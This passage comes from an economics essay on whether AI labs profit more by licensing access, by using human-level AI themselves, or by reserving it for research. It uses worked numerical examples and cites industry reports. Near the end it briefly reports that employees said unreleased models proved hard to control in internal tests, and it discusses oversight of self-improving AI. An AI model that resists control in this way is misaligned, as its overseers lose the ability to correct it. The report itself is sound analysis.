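| Royalty of $45 | $77.50 | 22.5 | $1,012.50 | $506.25 |
| Highest flat fee | $55 | 45 | $1,625 | $400 |
| Direct entry | $55 | 45 | $2,025 | $0 |

Under the royalty, the lab and the monopolist each add a margin to the same product. The monopolist treats the lab's $45 as a real cost and adds its own margin on top, and the high price drives away half of the customers. Riordan discusses this double markup as a standard reason for a supplier to take over the next stage of production.

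A flat fee removes the double markup. Once the monopolist has paid, each extra unit costs it only $10, so it charges $55 and makes $2,025 before the fee. It was already making $400 without the lab, so the most it will pay is the difference, $1,625. Arrow noticed the same effect when comparing incentives to invent. A monopolist values an invention less than an outsider would because part of the new profit replaces profit it already had. The flat fee therefore recovers about $612 of the $1,012 the lab gave up by charging a royalty instead of entering.

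To get even $1,625, the lab must know the monopolist's costs and be able to refuse to bargain. Riordan finds such one-sided offers implausible when the customer is large. If the two split the gain equally, the lab would get $812.50, less than the royalty would bring.

The lab can earn more if the monopolist believes the lab will otherwise enter the market. Entry would leave the monopolist with nothing, not even its old $400, so it might pay close to the full $2,025 to keep the lab out. The lab must be able to run the business for this threat to be credible, but it may never need to do so.

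If only one firm can use the system, however, something is keeping other firms out of the industry, perhaps a patent, a permit or a network of customers, and it may keep the lab out too. If nothing is keeping other firms out, the lab could probably license several newcomers at $45 a unit and collect $2,025 in royalties. Direct entry is clearly better only where the lab can get in and nobody else can, and it's hard to think of many industries like that.

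### One price list for every industry

The lab may have good customers in every industry and still charge them the wrong price. Suppose it sells to two competitive industries, and the system cuts the cost of a unit to $40 in the first and $10 in the second. Both have the demand and the old cost of the original example, and a unit of either product takes the same number of tokens. The best charge is $20 a unit in the first industry and $45 in the second, which would bring in a total of $2,825.

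Suppose the lab has to charge both industries the same token price. At $20 a unit, it earns $800 from the first industry and $1,400 from the second, for a total of $2,200. At $45, it loses the first industry and earns $2,025 from the second. The single price costs the lab at least $625 that it would keep if it ran both businesses itself.

To charge each industry a different price, the lab would again have to work out which customers would pay more. It would also have to stop customers who paid $20 from reselling access to those who should pay $45. Contracts tied to an industry or a result would help, as would the lab using the system itself where it is worth far more than the list price.

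Customers may also use less of the system than they should. This is Vernon and Graham's exception to the Chicago argument, which fails if buyers can replace the expensive input with something else. An engineering firm that pays a high token price might ask the system for three designs instead of thirty and have its own staff finish the job. The firm saves on fees, but the work costs more in total than it needs to, and the lab can't collect the money wasted on a worse method. A lab running the same business would order all thirty designs as long as each was worth the computing cost.

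### When customers become competitors

A lab has more to lose by licensing in an industry where it already runs a business. Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, divide the effect of licensing into a revenue effect (the money the licensee pays) and a rent dissipation effect (the profit the owner loses because it has a new competitor). If the owner has no other rivals, the loss is normally larger than the revenue, because one firm alone makes more profit than two competing firms do together.

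Whether a flat fee can work also depends on how much the invention lowers costs. In a simple example, an industry has two producers who choose their output, the lab and a rival whose cost is $60 a unit. If the lab's system lets it produce at $40 a unit, the lab makes $711 and the rival $44, or about $756 together. If the lab licenses the system to the rival, each makes $400 before the fee, or $800 together, so any flat fee between $311 and $356 leaves both better off. If the system lowers the cost to $10, the lab drives out the rival and makes $2,025. With a licence they would make only $1,800 between them, so the rival would not pay a fee large enough to persuade the lab to share the system.

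Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, reached the same conclusion for two rival producers that license for a fixed fee. Equally efficient firms tend to license minor innovations to each other, but they keep major ones to themselves. Human-level AI would presumably be a major innovation in any industry whose main cost is cognitive work. A lab that had entered such an industry would then have good reason to refuse its competitors access, even if it had been willing to license to them before entering.

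Competition between labs can lead them to license even when both would earn more if neither did. Suppose two labs have equally good $40 systems, each runs one business, and each could license one other firm and collect all of that firm's profit. If neither licenses, they make $400 each. If one does, there are three firms in the market making $225 each, so that lab collects $450 and the other is left with $225. The second lab can then raise its income to $288 by licensing as well, which leaves both with $288. Part of the lost profit from each new licensee falls on the other lab, and neither lab takes that part into account.

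Arora and Fosfuri developed this explanation because the theories of the time didn't account well for large companies licensing to likely competitors. Texas Instruments earned more than $1.8 billion in royalties between 1986 and 1993, about as much as its total net income in those years. Union Carbide licensed its plastics technology so freely that critics blamed the company for lowering profits across the industry, including its own.

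They also found that research labs with no products license more than producers do, and that their presence may push producers to license more as well. So a lab that stays out of an industry can undermine the plans of a lab that competes in it by licensing to that lab's rivals. If OpenAI kept its best system for its own software business, and Anthropic sold an equally good one to every software company, OpenAI would give up licensing fees without gaining exclusivity.

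### When selling access shortens the lead

These figures all cover a single period in which the lab's system stays scarce. Suppose the lab's lead would last two years if it kept the system to itself, but only one if it sold access. Once the lead ends, every firm can make the product for $40 and the lab earns nothing either way. If the lab earns $800 a year under either approach while its lead lasts, direct use brings in $1,600 in total and licensing brings in $800.

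Even when customers have lower costs, licensing can earn the lab less than direct use if it shortens the lab's lead. With the extra cost of $5 a unit, direct use earns $600 a year, or $1,200 over a two-year lead. Licensing earns $800 a year, so it earns more in total only if it preserves more than three-quarters of the lead.

Arrow gave the classic reason to expect such a loss. A buyer of information can reproduce it at little or no cost, so without legal protection, a single sale can destroy the seller's monopoly. The owner can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information privately. But Arrow added that private use might not be worth much, since others may be able to exploit the information better. Direct use and licensing each have a weakness, and it isn't obvious which is worse.

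API access is safer than selling information outright, because the customer sends requests and never holds the model. The closest parallel in Teece's account comes from the chemical industry, where licensees depend on a catalyst that the inventor supplies. They can use and even analyse the catalyst, but its structure doesn't reveal how to make it, and the inventor can stop supplying anyone who breaks the contract. The comparison is imperfect because an API customer can train another model on the answers it gets. How much time rivals gain this way is an empirical question.

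An API also helps with a paradox that Arrow described. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A customer can try a model on a few hundred of its own problems for a few dollars and judge the results without learning how the model works.

Direct use also reveals some of what the lab knows, even if no engineer leaves, because any productive use of information reveals at least part of it, as Arrow observed. Teece's best-known example is EMI, the British company that invented the CAT scanner. EMI sold scanners under its own name and introduced them in the United States in 1973. Within six years it had lost its lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business. If a rival would catch up just as soon whether or not the lab sells access, the lab gains nothing by refusing to sell.

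Licensing also reaches more industries at once. Suppose that twenty industries look like the one in the example, and that the lab can manage businesses in two of them. Direct use earns $1,600 a year, or $3,200 over the two-year lead. Licensing to all twenty earns $16,000 over a one-year lead. Even if selling access cut the lead to three months, licensing would still earn $4,000. With a two-year lead from direct use and a one-year lead from licensing, the lab would need to run businesses in more than ten of the twenty industries to earn more than it would from fees.

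It is also hard for a lab to protect its lead by withholding its best model from one industry. If rivals learn from the model's outputs, they can do so through a programmer's account as easily as through a hedge fund's. Selling to programmers but not to hedge funds may protect the lab's trading profits, but it does little to slow rivals who are copying the model. To keep the longer lead, the lab would have to give up access fees from almost everyone.

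### Conditions that favour each course

An industry can meet several of these conditions at once. The dollar figures come from the invented example, so they show the direction of each effect but not its likely size.

| Condition | Course that earns more | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Customers compete, and the lab can charge for each unit they sell | Neither | $800 either way |
| Customers have lower costs than the lab | Licensing | $800 against $600 |
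| The system is useful in far more industries than the lab could enter | Licensing | $16,000 against $3,200 |
| Another lab licenses an equally good system | Licensing | $288 against $225 |
| Customers compete on price, and the lab can charge only a flat fee | Direct use, or one exclusive licence | $800 against nothing |
| The only possible customer is a monopolist that the lab could displace | Direct use | $2,025 against $1,625 at most |
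| Selling access halves the lead, and the lab can run the business as well as its customers | Direct use | $1,600 against $800 |

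## The case that competition leaves labs with little either way

In nearly all of these calculations, only one lab has a system good enough for the work. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models, and if their human-level systems turn out about equally good, both selling access and using the systems directly could earn little profit.

### A price war between identical sellers

Suppose two labs sell access to equally good systems. Each customer has a task worth $20, and the computing power for it costs either lab $2. If both labs charge $20, they split the customers. But either could win them all by charging slightly less, so the labs undercut each other until the price reaches $2. Below that they would lose money on every task, and a lab that raised its price would lose every customer.

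Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883. They also call it the Bertrand paradox, because it seems odd that two sellers are enough to eliminate profit.

Most firms avoid this result, usually because their products differ or because switching is a nuisance. Narayanan and Kapur argue that labs selling access to models will find it unusually hard to avoid. At least three companies make leading models that behave much alike, and customers can see this from hundreds of public tests. New research ideas spread quickly, so the labs spend similar amounts to reach a given quality. Data centres can serve customers almost anywhere, so labs lack the local monopolies that railways often had. Routing software lets customers change models with very little work. The labs would also struggle to agree to keep prices up, because sellers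 of slightly weaker models would undercut them.

A price of $2 leaves nothing to cover the cost of training the model. If prices stayed that low, some labs would have to merge, quit or stop training new models. The survivors might then be able to charge more, so even a severe price war may not be permanent.

### Recovering trillions at a thin margin

Narayanan and Kapur also ask whether the industry could make up for thin margins with enormous sales. They use projections that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering $4 trillion in five years would take $800 billion of profit a year. At a net margin of 5%, which is higher than most airlines earn, that would require $16 trillion of revenue a year. Recovering $8 trillion over the same period would require $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of world output and half of what the world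 pays for labour.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Net margin is the share of revenue left after all costs, which normally include depreciation, the yearly charge for ageing chips and buildings. A company with a 5% net margin has therefore earned that 5% after recovering that year's part of its investment. If the industry instead kept 50 cents of each dollar of revenue before paying for the infrastructure, it could recover the same investment with $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion of revenue a year. That is still 24 to 47 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

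### Why products might still make money

Narayanan and Kapur don't conclude that the labs are doomed. They see two ways out: near-monopoly control of the market, which they think unlikely, or selling products and services built on the models. Sellers of business software have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, even though rivals could write similar programs. (The gross margin is what remains of revenue after the direct cost of supplying the product.)

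Customers stay with these sellers mainly because leaving is so much trouble. A company that uses an AI product for two years builds up stored conversations, indexed documents, custom instructions and working habits around it. It could replace the underlying model in an afternoon, but it would have to rebuild everything else. Multi-year contracts and prepaid credits make leaving more expensive. Staff may also learn one company's product and forget how to work without it. Some users grow fond of a particular model, and OpenAI had to bring back GPT-4o after users protested.

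Buyers also find it hard to judge some kinds of work even after they have received it. Clients often can't tell whether a lawyer's advice was good, so they rely on reputation rather than simply hiring the cheapest lawyer. Narayanan and Kapur speculate that AI systems doing similar work could benefit from the same caution.

Other attempts to keep customers have been less successful. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots failed to tie customers to the company, and large buyers may refuse to sign a contract unless they can move their data elsewhere. Microsoft and Google can add AI to software that companies already pay for, which makes it hard for OpenAI and Anthropic to compete on price.

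Most of these products are still a form of licensing, so Narayanan and Kapur give labs a reason to sell something better than raw model access, but little reason to withhold access and run a hedge fund instead.

### If self-improving systems become alike

A bleaker version of the competition view is that labs will earn less as their systems get better. It relies on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build its successor. Labs now differ partly because each has its own tricks for training models and running them cheaply. A human-level system that works on AI research could find most of those tricks itself. If several labs have such systems, similar data and the same chips, they should arrive at designs that perform about equally well, even if the details differ.

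The labs would then have little to compete on except the price of electricity and cooling. A lab that found a cheaper site for its data centres would profit from the site rather than from its AI. Specialised models wouldn't help for long either, since every lab's general system could design them. The main exception is private data. A lab with records of millions of coding sessions might train a better coding model than its rivals, or sell the records to them. Its profit would then come from the data, much as Bloomberg profits from selling financial data to hedge funds that compete with one another.

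The argument's weakest assumption is that labs would have similar hardware and enough time for their designs to converge. If one lab starts improving its system a few months before the others and has more chips, its system may get further ahead before that happens. The argument is more convincing about where the industry will end up than about how much the first lab could earn before then.

### Does direct use escape the price war?

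A lab can profit by using the system itself first, but only while it has no rival with an equally good one. In the earlier example, in which the system cuts the cost of a product from $60 to $40, a lab with no rival makes $800 by entering the industry. If a second lab enters with an equally good system and they compete on price, the product soon sells for $40 and neither makes a profit, just as if they had competed on the price of AI access.

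The labs earn more by selling the product themselves than by licensing if competition is gentler in the product's market than in the market for access. If the two labs compete by choosing how much to sell instead of undercutting each other's prices, they make $400 each. They would make nothing by licensing if they undercut each other's royalties down to zero. Competition may be gentler for software with loyal users, and a patent keeps other firms from selling the same drug.

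Labs could also enter different industries. In the earlier example with twenty industries, three labs could each manage businesses in two, with no overlap, and each earn $1,600 a year. But any lab could still spoil this arrangement by licensing its AI to the other labs' competitors.

A toy example from the debate over whether Western countries should have a single project to build human-level AI deals with this temptation. Setting up an API, with staff to watch for misuse, costs a lab $10 million. A lone seller earns $100 million from it at monopoly prices. If several labs sell, the price falls to the cost of computing, and each loses its $10 million. For a lab with one rival, the outcomes are:

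| | Rival doesn't sell | Rival sells |
|---|---|---|
| The lab sells | Gains $90 million | Loses $10 million |
| The lab doesn't sell | $0 | $0 |

The labs would all rather nobody sold than everybody did, so they might all hold back without any formal agreement. But on these figures that isn't stable, because a lab that expects the others to hold back can gain $90 million by selling. The labs would need something else to restrain them, such as the fear that the others would respond with a price war, or profitable businesses of their own that they wanted to protect.

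Even the person who proposed the example thought the outcome fairly unlikely. A basic API might cost little to set up, and the first seller may keep an advantage after rivals arrive, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Also, when a company could profit from selling a service, at least one usually sells it.

### What innovators have kept in the past

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains from innovation in American business between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers.

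Nordhaus compared productivity growth with the profits that companies made beyond a normal return on their capital. In his model, an innovator starts with a share of the gain from an invention, and that share shrinks every year as others imitate it. Nordhaus estimated the initial share at about 7% and the yearly loss at about 20% of the remaining share. An invention that saved the economy $100 a year would therefore earn its owner $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $2.30 in the sixth. The owner would collect about $35 in total, even if the savings lasted forever.

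This figure is an average across innovators, a few of whom became extremely rich while many earned nothing extra. Productivity grows partly for reasons that no company could charge for, such as public research and better-educated workers, so companies may have kept more than 2.2% of the gains from their own inventions. The estimate also leaves out normal returns, which a lab's investors would receive as well.

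For the hypothetical system that adds $12 trillion a year to world output, 2.2% is $264 billion a year. That would be a huge profit for one company, but several labs and their suppliers might have to share it. Human-level AI could also differ greatly from the average invention. It may be harder to copy than most because it needs so many chips, or rivals may catch up much faster than 20% a year implies.

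### How long leads last now

The best models from different labs have been very close in capability. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, scored the top models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic within about 3 points of one another on an index that combines many tests. That gap was smaller than the uncertainty in each score. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the leader by an average of 8 points, which Epoch AI equated to four months. At that rate, 3 points would be about six weeks.

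Those models are already out of date, but a lab seldom leads for long before somebody releases another model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025.

There are many more measurements of the gap between closed and open-weight models. This gap matters for prices because any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up how long ago a closed model had first reached each open model's score on a general index. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have run their own tests. AISI's are reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight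 Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes a more recent estimate for hacking and other cyber skills.

| Date in 2026 | Measured by | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | General | 3 |
| December | Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General | 6 |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
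| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| May | Epoch AI | The best on each day since January | General | 4 |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, partly non-public | 8 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old, while on CAISI's it matched one that was eight months old. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, similarly found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for tests they have seen, so the longer lags are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI's average also favors open models, because it counts an open model as having caught up when the closed one is not clearly better. Under a stricter rule, the lag was six months.

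It isn't clear whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues found that each time a closed model introduced a new kind of ability, open models took about half as long to match it as the time before. They needed eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model, and roughly five to six for the first reliable agents. AISI also found a narrower gap than in 2025, but Epoch AI found that the gap had widened slightly, to four months from an earlier average of three.

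All of these figures compare models by public release date, and a lab may have had its model privately for some time before that. Still, they broadly support the competition view. A lead over another top lab lasts weeks or a few months, and a lead over free alternatives usually lasts three to eight months.

### What copying contributes

The more a lab's rivals gain from distillation (training their own models on its model's outputs), the longer the lab could extend its lead by refusing access.

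Labs with less computing power may gain a lot by training on a better model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looked at labs with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Training on a better model's outputs might let such labs reach a given ability with several times less computing power, though Epoch AI considered the evidence patchy. It doesn't take much text either. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

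However, a distilled model doesn't gain all of the original model's abilities. When DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models, the smallest scored 34% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%. Long tasks also require a lot of training by trial and error, which a rival has to do for itself. Epoch AI guessed that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but doesn't close it.

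Interconnects (2026), a newsletter that follows open models closely, doubts that distillation explains much of the latest progress. It judged that distillation contributed relatively little, if anything, to Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July. Moonshot reported that its new design and training methods turned computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous version's. Labs also learn from one another without using the outputs of each other's models. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other labs built their own within months, in some cases with much less computing power.

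Refusing access would therefore slow labs that are short of chips much more than it would slow OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the resources to make the same discoveries themselves. If a lab is six weeks ahead of another top lab and six months ahead of the open models, its monopoly will end when the other top lab catches up, and refusing access barely delays that.

### Scarce chips and few sellers

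The first objection to the competition view is that a lab can't serve every customer. In Bertrand's model, a lab that cuts its price takes the whole market, so it needs enough chips to supply everyone.

Suppose the example at the start of this section has 100 customers, each with one task worth $20. If each lab has chips for only 50 tasks, neither gains by cutting its price, because both are already full at $20. If each has chips for 60 tasks, a lab that charges $20 while its rival charges less still gets the 40 customers the rival can't serve, and makes 40 × $18, or $720. Undercutting the rival to sell 60 tasks earns more than that only if the lower price is above $14. So the price moves between $14 and $20, well above the $2 cost of a task.

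| Tasks each lab can handle | Price | Average profit of each lab, before paying for chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $20 | $900 |
| 60 | $14 to $20 | $720 |
| 75 | $8 to $20 | $450 |
| 90 | $4 to $20 | $180 |
| 100 | $2 | $0 |

Labs can together have somewhat more capacity than the market needs and still charge well above cost. Prices fall all the way to cost only when each lab could serve the whole market alone.

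Anthropic's accounts suggest that the price war has not started. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the company's revenue comes from customers' use of tokens rather than from subscriptions, so it depends heavily on the business that in theory should earn nothing. Sacra, which researches private companies, calculated that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. That spending includes research, so customers paid at least $1.72 for every dollar of computing used to serve them.

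The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter. The true figure was probably higher, because all of Anthropic's computing, including what it used for research, cost only about 48% of revenue that quarter.

Much less is left after the other costs. Anthropic's operating margin was minus 3% in the third quarter under standard accounting rules, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). Without a charge of nearly $2 billion for charitable contributions, it would have been about 8%. That isn't far above the 5% in Narayanan and Kapur's calculation, though their margin is also after interest and taxes.

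A shortage of computing power can also help chip owners more than labs. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss on short-term contracts that cost it $5 billion, and its ratio of revenue to computing costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72. Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, whose work Narayanan and Kapur discuss, expect profits to go to hardware suppliers and the firms that use the models, leaving little for the labs. Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage is temporary, because companies will build more data centres and models will need less computing.

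Interconnects argues that margins might outlast the shortage, since a small improvement in a coding agent is worth a lot to someone who uses it all day, and people who rely on these agents will always pay for the best one. Its writer would pay $2,000 a month, and expects the leading labs to become an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, like cloud computing today. Customers already pay large premiums. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6 on tasks that both solved every time. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

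But Interconnects also argues that strong open models greatly reduce the margins closed labs can hope for. Some customers already use open models heavily. By August, Fireworks, which runs open models for others, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the best closed model in September, at 60% of the price.

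Interconnects expects labs to respond by delaying API access to their best models, to save computing power for more profitable uses and to avoid distillation. In that case, competition would push labs towards their own products, while they kept selling access to older models.

### What a longer lead is worth

A lab that stays three months ahead always has a better model to sell, but it has to compete with models as good as its own from three months ago. Suppose the best model does a task worth $20, and an older one does it well enough to be worth $15 and costs $2 to use. The older model leaves the customer $13 better off, so the leader can charge at most $7. If the leader's model also costs $2 to run, the lab makes $5 a task instead of the $18 it would make with no competitor. It can keep earning that $5 for as long as it renews its lead, unlike a lab that leads for three months and then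 loses its advantage.

If a lab loses its lead for good, its total profit depends on how soon it started earning. In an invented example, a lab can earn $4 billion a month by selling access, starting at once, or $6 billion a month by using the AI directly, after six months spent setting up businesses. Once the lead ends, competition eliminates the profit from selling access. The last column assumes that a business started before then keeps half its profit for another two years, because its customers are slow to leave.

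| Lead | Selling access | Direct use, if profits end with the lead | Direct use, if customers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $12 billion | $0 | $0 |
| 12 months | $48 billion | $36 billion | $108 billion |
| 36 months | $144 billion | $180 billion | $252 billion |

If a lab's profits end when its lead does, using the AI directly earns more than selling access only if the lead lasts more than 18 months, far longer than any current estimate. If customers stay after the lead ends, a 12-month lead is more than enough. But a lab that sold access through its own products might also keep its customers, and it could start earning from them sooner.

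With a lead of three months, the lab in this example would not open its own businesses in time. Direct use could still be profitable in a field the lab can enter almost immediately, perhaps trading, but it would take very large profits to cover the infrastructure. To recover $1 trillion of investment before its lead ended, a lab would need a profit of $333 billion a month for three months, $83 billion a month for a year, or $28 billion a month for three years. Even $28 billion is about five times Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter.

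## The case for keeping the system for AI research

The case for keeping human-level AI for research is that it would be worth most in the lab's own research department. A lab with a three-month lead has no time to set up a drug company, but its research department can use a new system on the day it finishes training. Selling access to the lab's best system, or running a hedge fund with it, also takes chips and people away from building a better one.

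### Why a lab might stop releasing its best model

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, predicts in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that the leading labs will increasingly keep their best models to themselves unless a rule stops them. He thinks the drawbacks of releasing a model are growing while the benefit to the lab is falling.

Releasing a model takes a lot of work. The lab has to build filters against misuse, design interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in skills its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work slows down research, so a lab that is racing its rivals has a reason to skip the release.

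As progress gets faster, the same delay in releasing a model leaves the public further behind. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in the time people take to do them. That length has doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a private model four months ahead of the lab's public one can handle tasks twice as long. If research sped up until the length doubled every two months, the same four-month lead would let it handle tasks four times as long. Patel suspects that the delay will also grow.

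Patel also expects releases to become unpopular. If each new model threatens the jobs of another group of office workers, the public or the government may turn against the labs, whereas internal research might not provoke the same reaction.

Patel argues that a lab would make much more money in the long run by being the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, than by selling a little more access to its current AI. This step in the argument is the hardest to accept. If another lab builds a system about as good six weeks later, competition will soon bring prices down, and the first lab will have gained about six weeks of high profits. The gain would be as large as Patel thinks only if an early lead in self-improvement grows, or if the leading lab uses it to do something rivals can't undo.

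Forecasters also disagree about whether such a race will finish soon. In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to outdo every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. A lab that shared Erdil's view and kept its system for research would give up sales it could count on for about a 20% chance of such rapid progress.

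### What the labs keep private

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, because the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

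OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it.

The employees were worried about safety rather than profit, but withholding models would also change the business. In one option Mills describes, the company keeps its best model internal and offers outsiders products for office work, science or mathematics. That would move the labs closer to using their AI directly, whether or not it earned more than selling access.

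METR's chart gives a rough way to convert a release delay into a gap in ability between a lab's private and public models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, a private model seven months ahead could do tasks more than three times as long as the public one can. With a two-month delay, the tasks would be about 1.4 times as long.

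These ratios are more reliable than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while one plausible kind of error could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Anthropic also uses a lot of its own product. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel's summary of a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimated that Anthropic accounted for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that training, experiments and internal Claude use took more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power.

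Customers use less than 30% of Anthropic's computing power. If a unit of Claude use takes the same computing power inside and outside the company, Anthropic's own use of Claude takes up to 15%, and training and experiments take at least 55%. By this measure Anthropic is already mainly a research organisation, though it pays for much of the research by selling access.

### What Anthropic told investors

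Mowshowitz reads the prospectus (S-1) that Anthropic filed in October 2026 as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at "closing the loop". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses this phrase for a stage at which AI agents build and train models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves Claude. The company had not reached that stage and said it might never do so.

In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic said it may imminently see "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its own safety policy (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*). It based this on internal estimates for future models and said that no current model had crossed the threshold. It also told investors that it did not expect to be able to let Claude design successive generations of models safely without meaningful human supervision.

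The company may not know how fast it is moving. It admitted in the amended filing that it had once failed to notice in time a large jump in its pace of development, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). The site also noted that sceptics might dismiss the warning as advertising, since a company selling shares gains from appearing close to a breakthrough.

### How much faster research has become

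Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. But coding is only part of building a model. If it took 57% of the time and nothing else got faster, an eightfold speed-up in coding would only double the overall pace.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic also judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR published it with so much redacted that outsiders can't check the evidence.

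Models do much worse at work that calls for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. Labs can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer. Training a model to choose research directions this way is much harder, because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good.

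AI looks less capable in records of how employees use it than in test scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the estimated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded and 41 times as long as those Google recorded. So the doubling of task length on METR's chart probably overstates how quickly AI is taking over research.

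The commercial value of faster research depends on how much faster it is than rivals' research. Even a twofold speed-up would matter a great deal if only one lab had it, because that lab would do two years' work in one and add twelve months of progress to its lead. But if its rivals' systems doubled their pace too, a lab that was six weeks ahead would still be about six weeks ahead.

### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

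Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power for a year and can't buy more. Each unit earns $1 billion if it serves customers. If the lab puts all 100 units into research, the resulting system adds G billion dollars to its later profit. Assume research has diminishing returns, so that r units add G × √(r/100) billion dollars. Then 25 units produce half the gain of 100.

The best split depends on G:

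| Units for research | Income from customers | Total if G is $120 billion | Total if G is $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 25 | $75 billion | $135 billion | $275 billion |
| 36 | $64 billion | $136 billion | $304 billion |
| 64 | $36 billion | $132 billion | $356 billion |
| 100 | $0 | $120 billion | $400 billion |

If G is $120 billion, the lab does best by putting 36 units into research and using 64 to serve customers. Once G exceeds $200 billion, twice what the lab could earn by using every chip for customers, even the last unit put into research is worth more than the sale it replaces. If G is $400 billion, for example, the lab does best to serve nobody.

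But if rivals have a two-in-three chance of winning the $400 billion prize, and the lab gains nothing when they do, the prize is worth $133 billion to the lab on average. The lab should then put about 44 units into research and use the rest to serve customers. Strong competition can therefore keep a lab selling access even when the prize is very large.

The lab also has bills to pay. If it needs $60 billion in cash this year and has no savings, it must keep 60 units for customers. With G at $400 billion and no rivals, using the remaining 40 units for research would bring its total to $313 billion, $87 billion less than if it used all its chips for research. It would do better to borrow the $60 billion, if investors also believed in the prize.

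### What the lab gets from its customers

Anthropic, for one, still needs to sell. It had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter and $895.4 billion of commitments to pay for computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, covering the commitments would take all of its revenue for 13 years. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised. That would pay for a long pause in sales, but it is only about 15% of the commitments.

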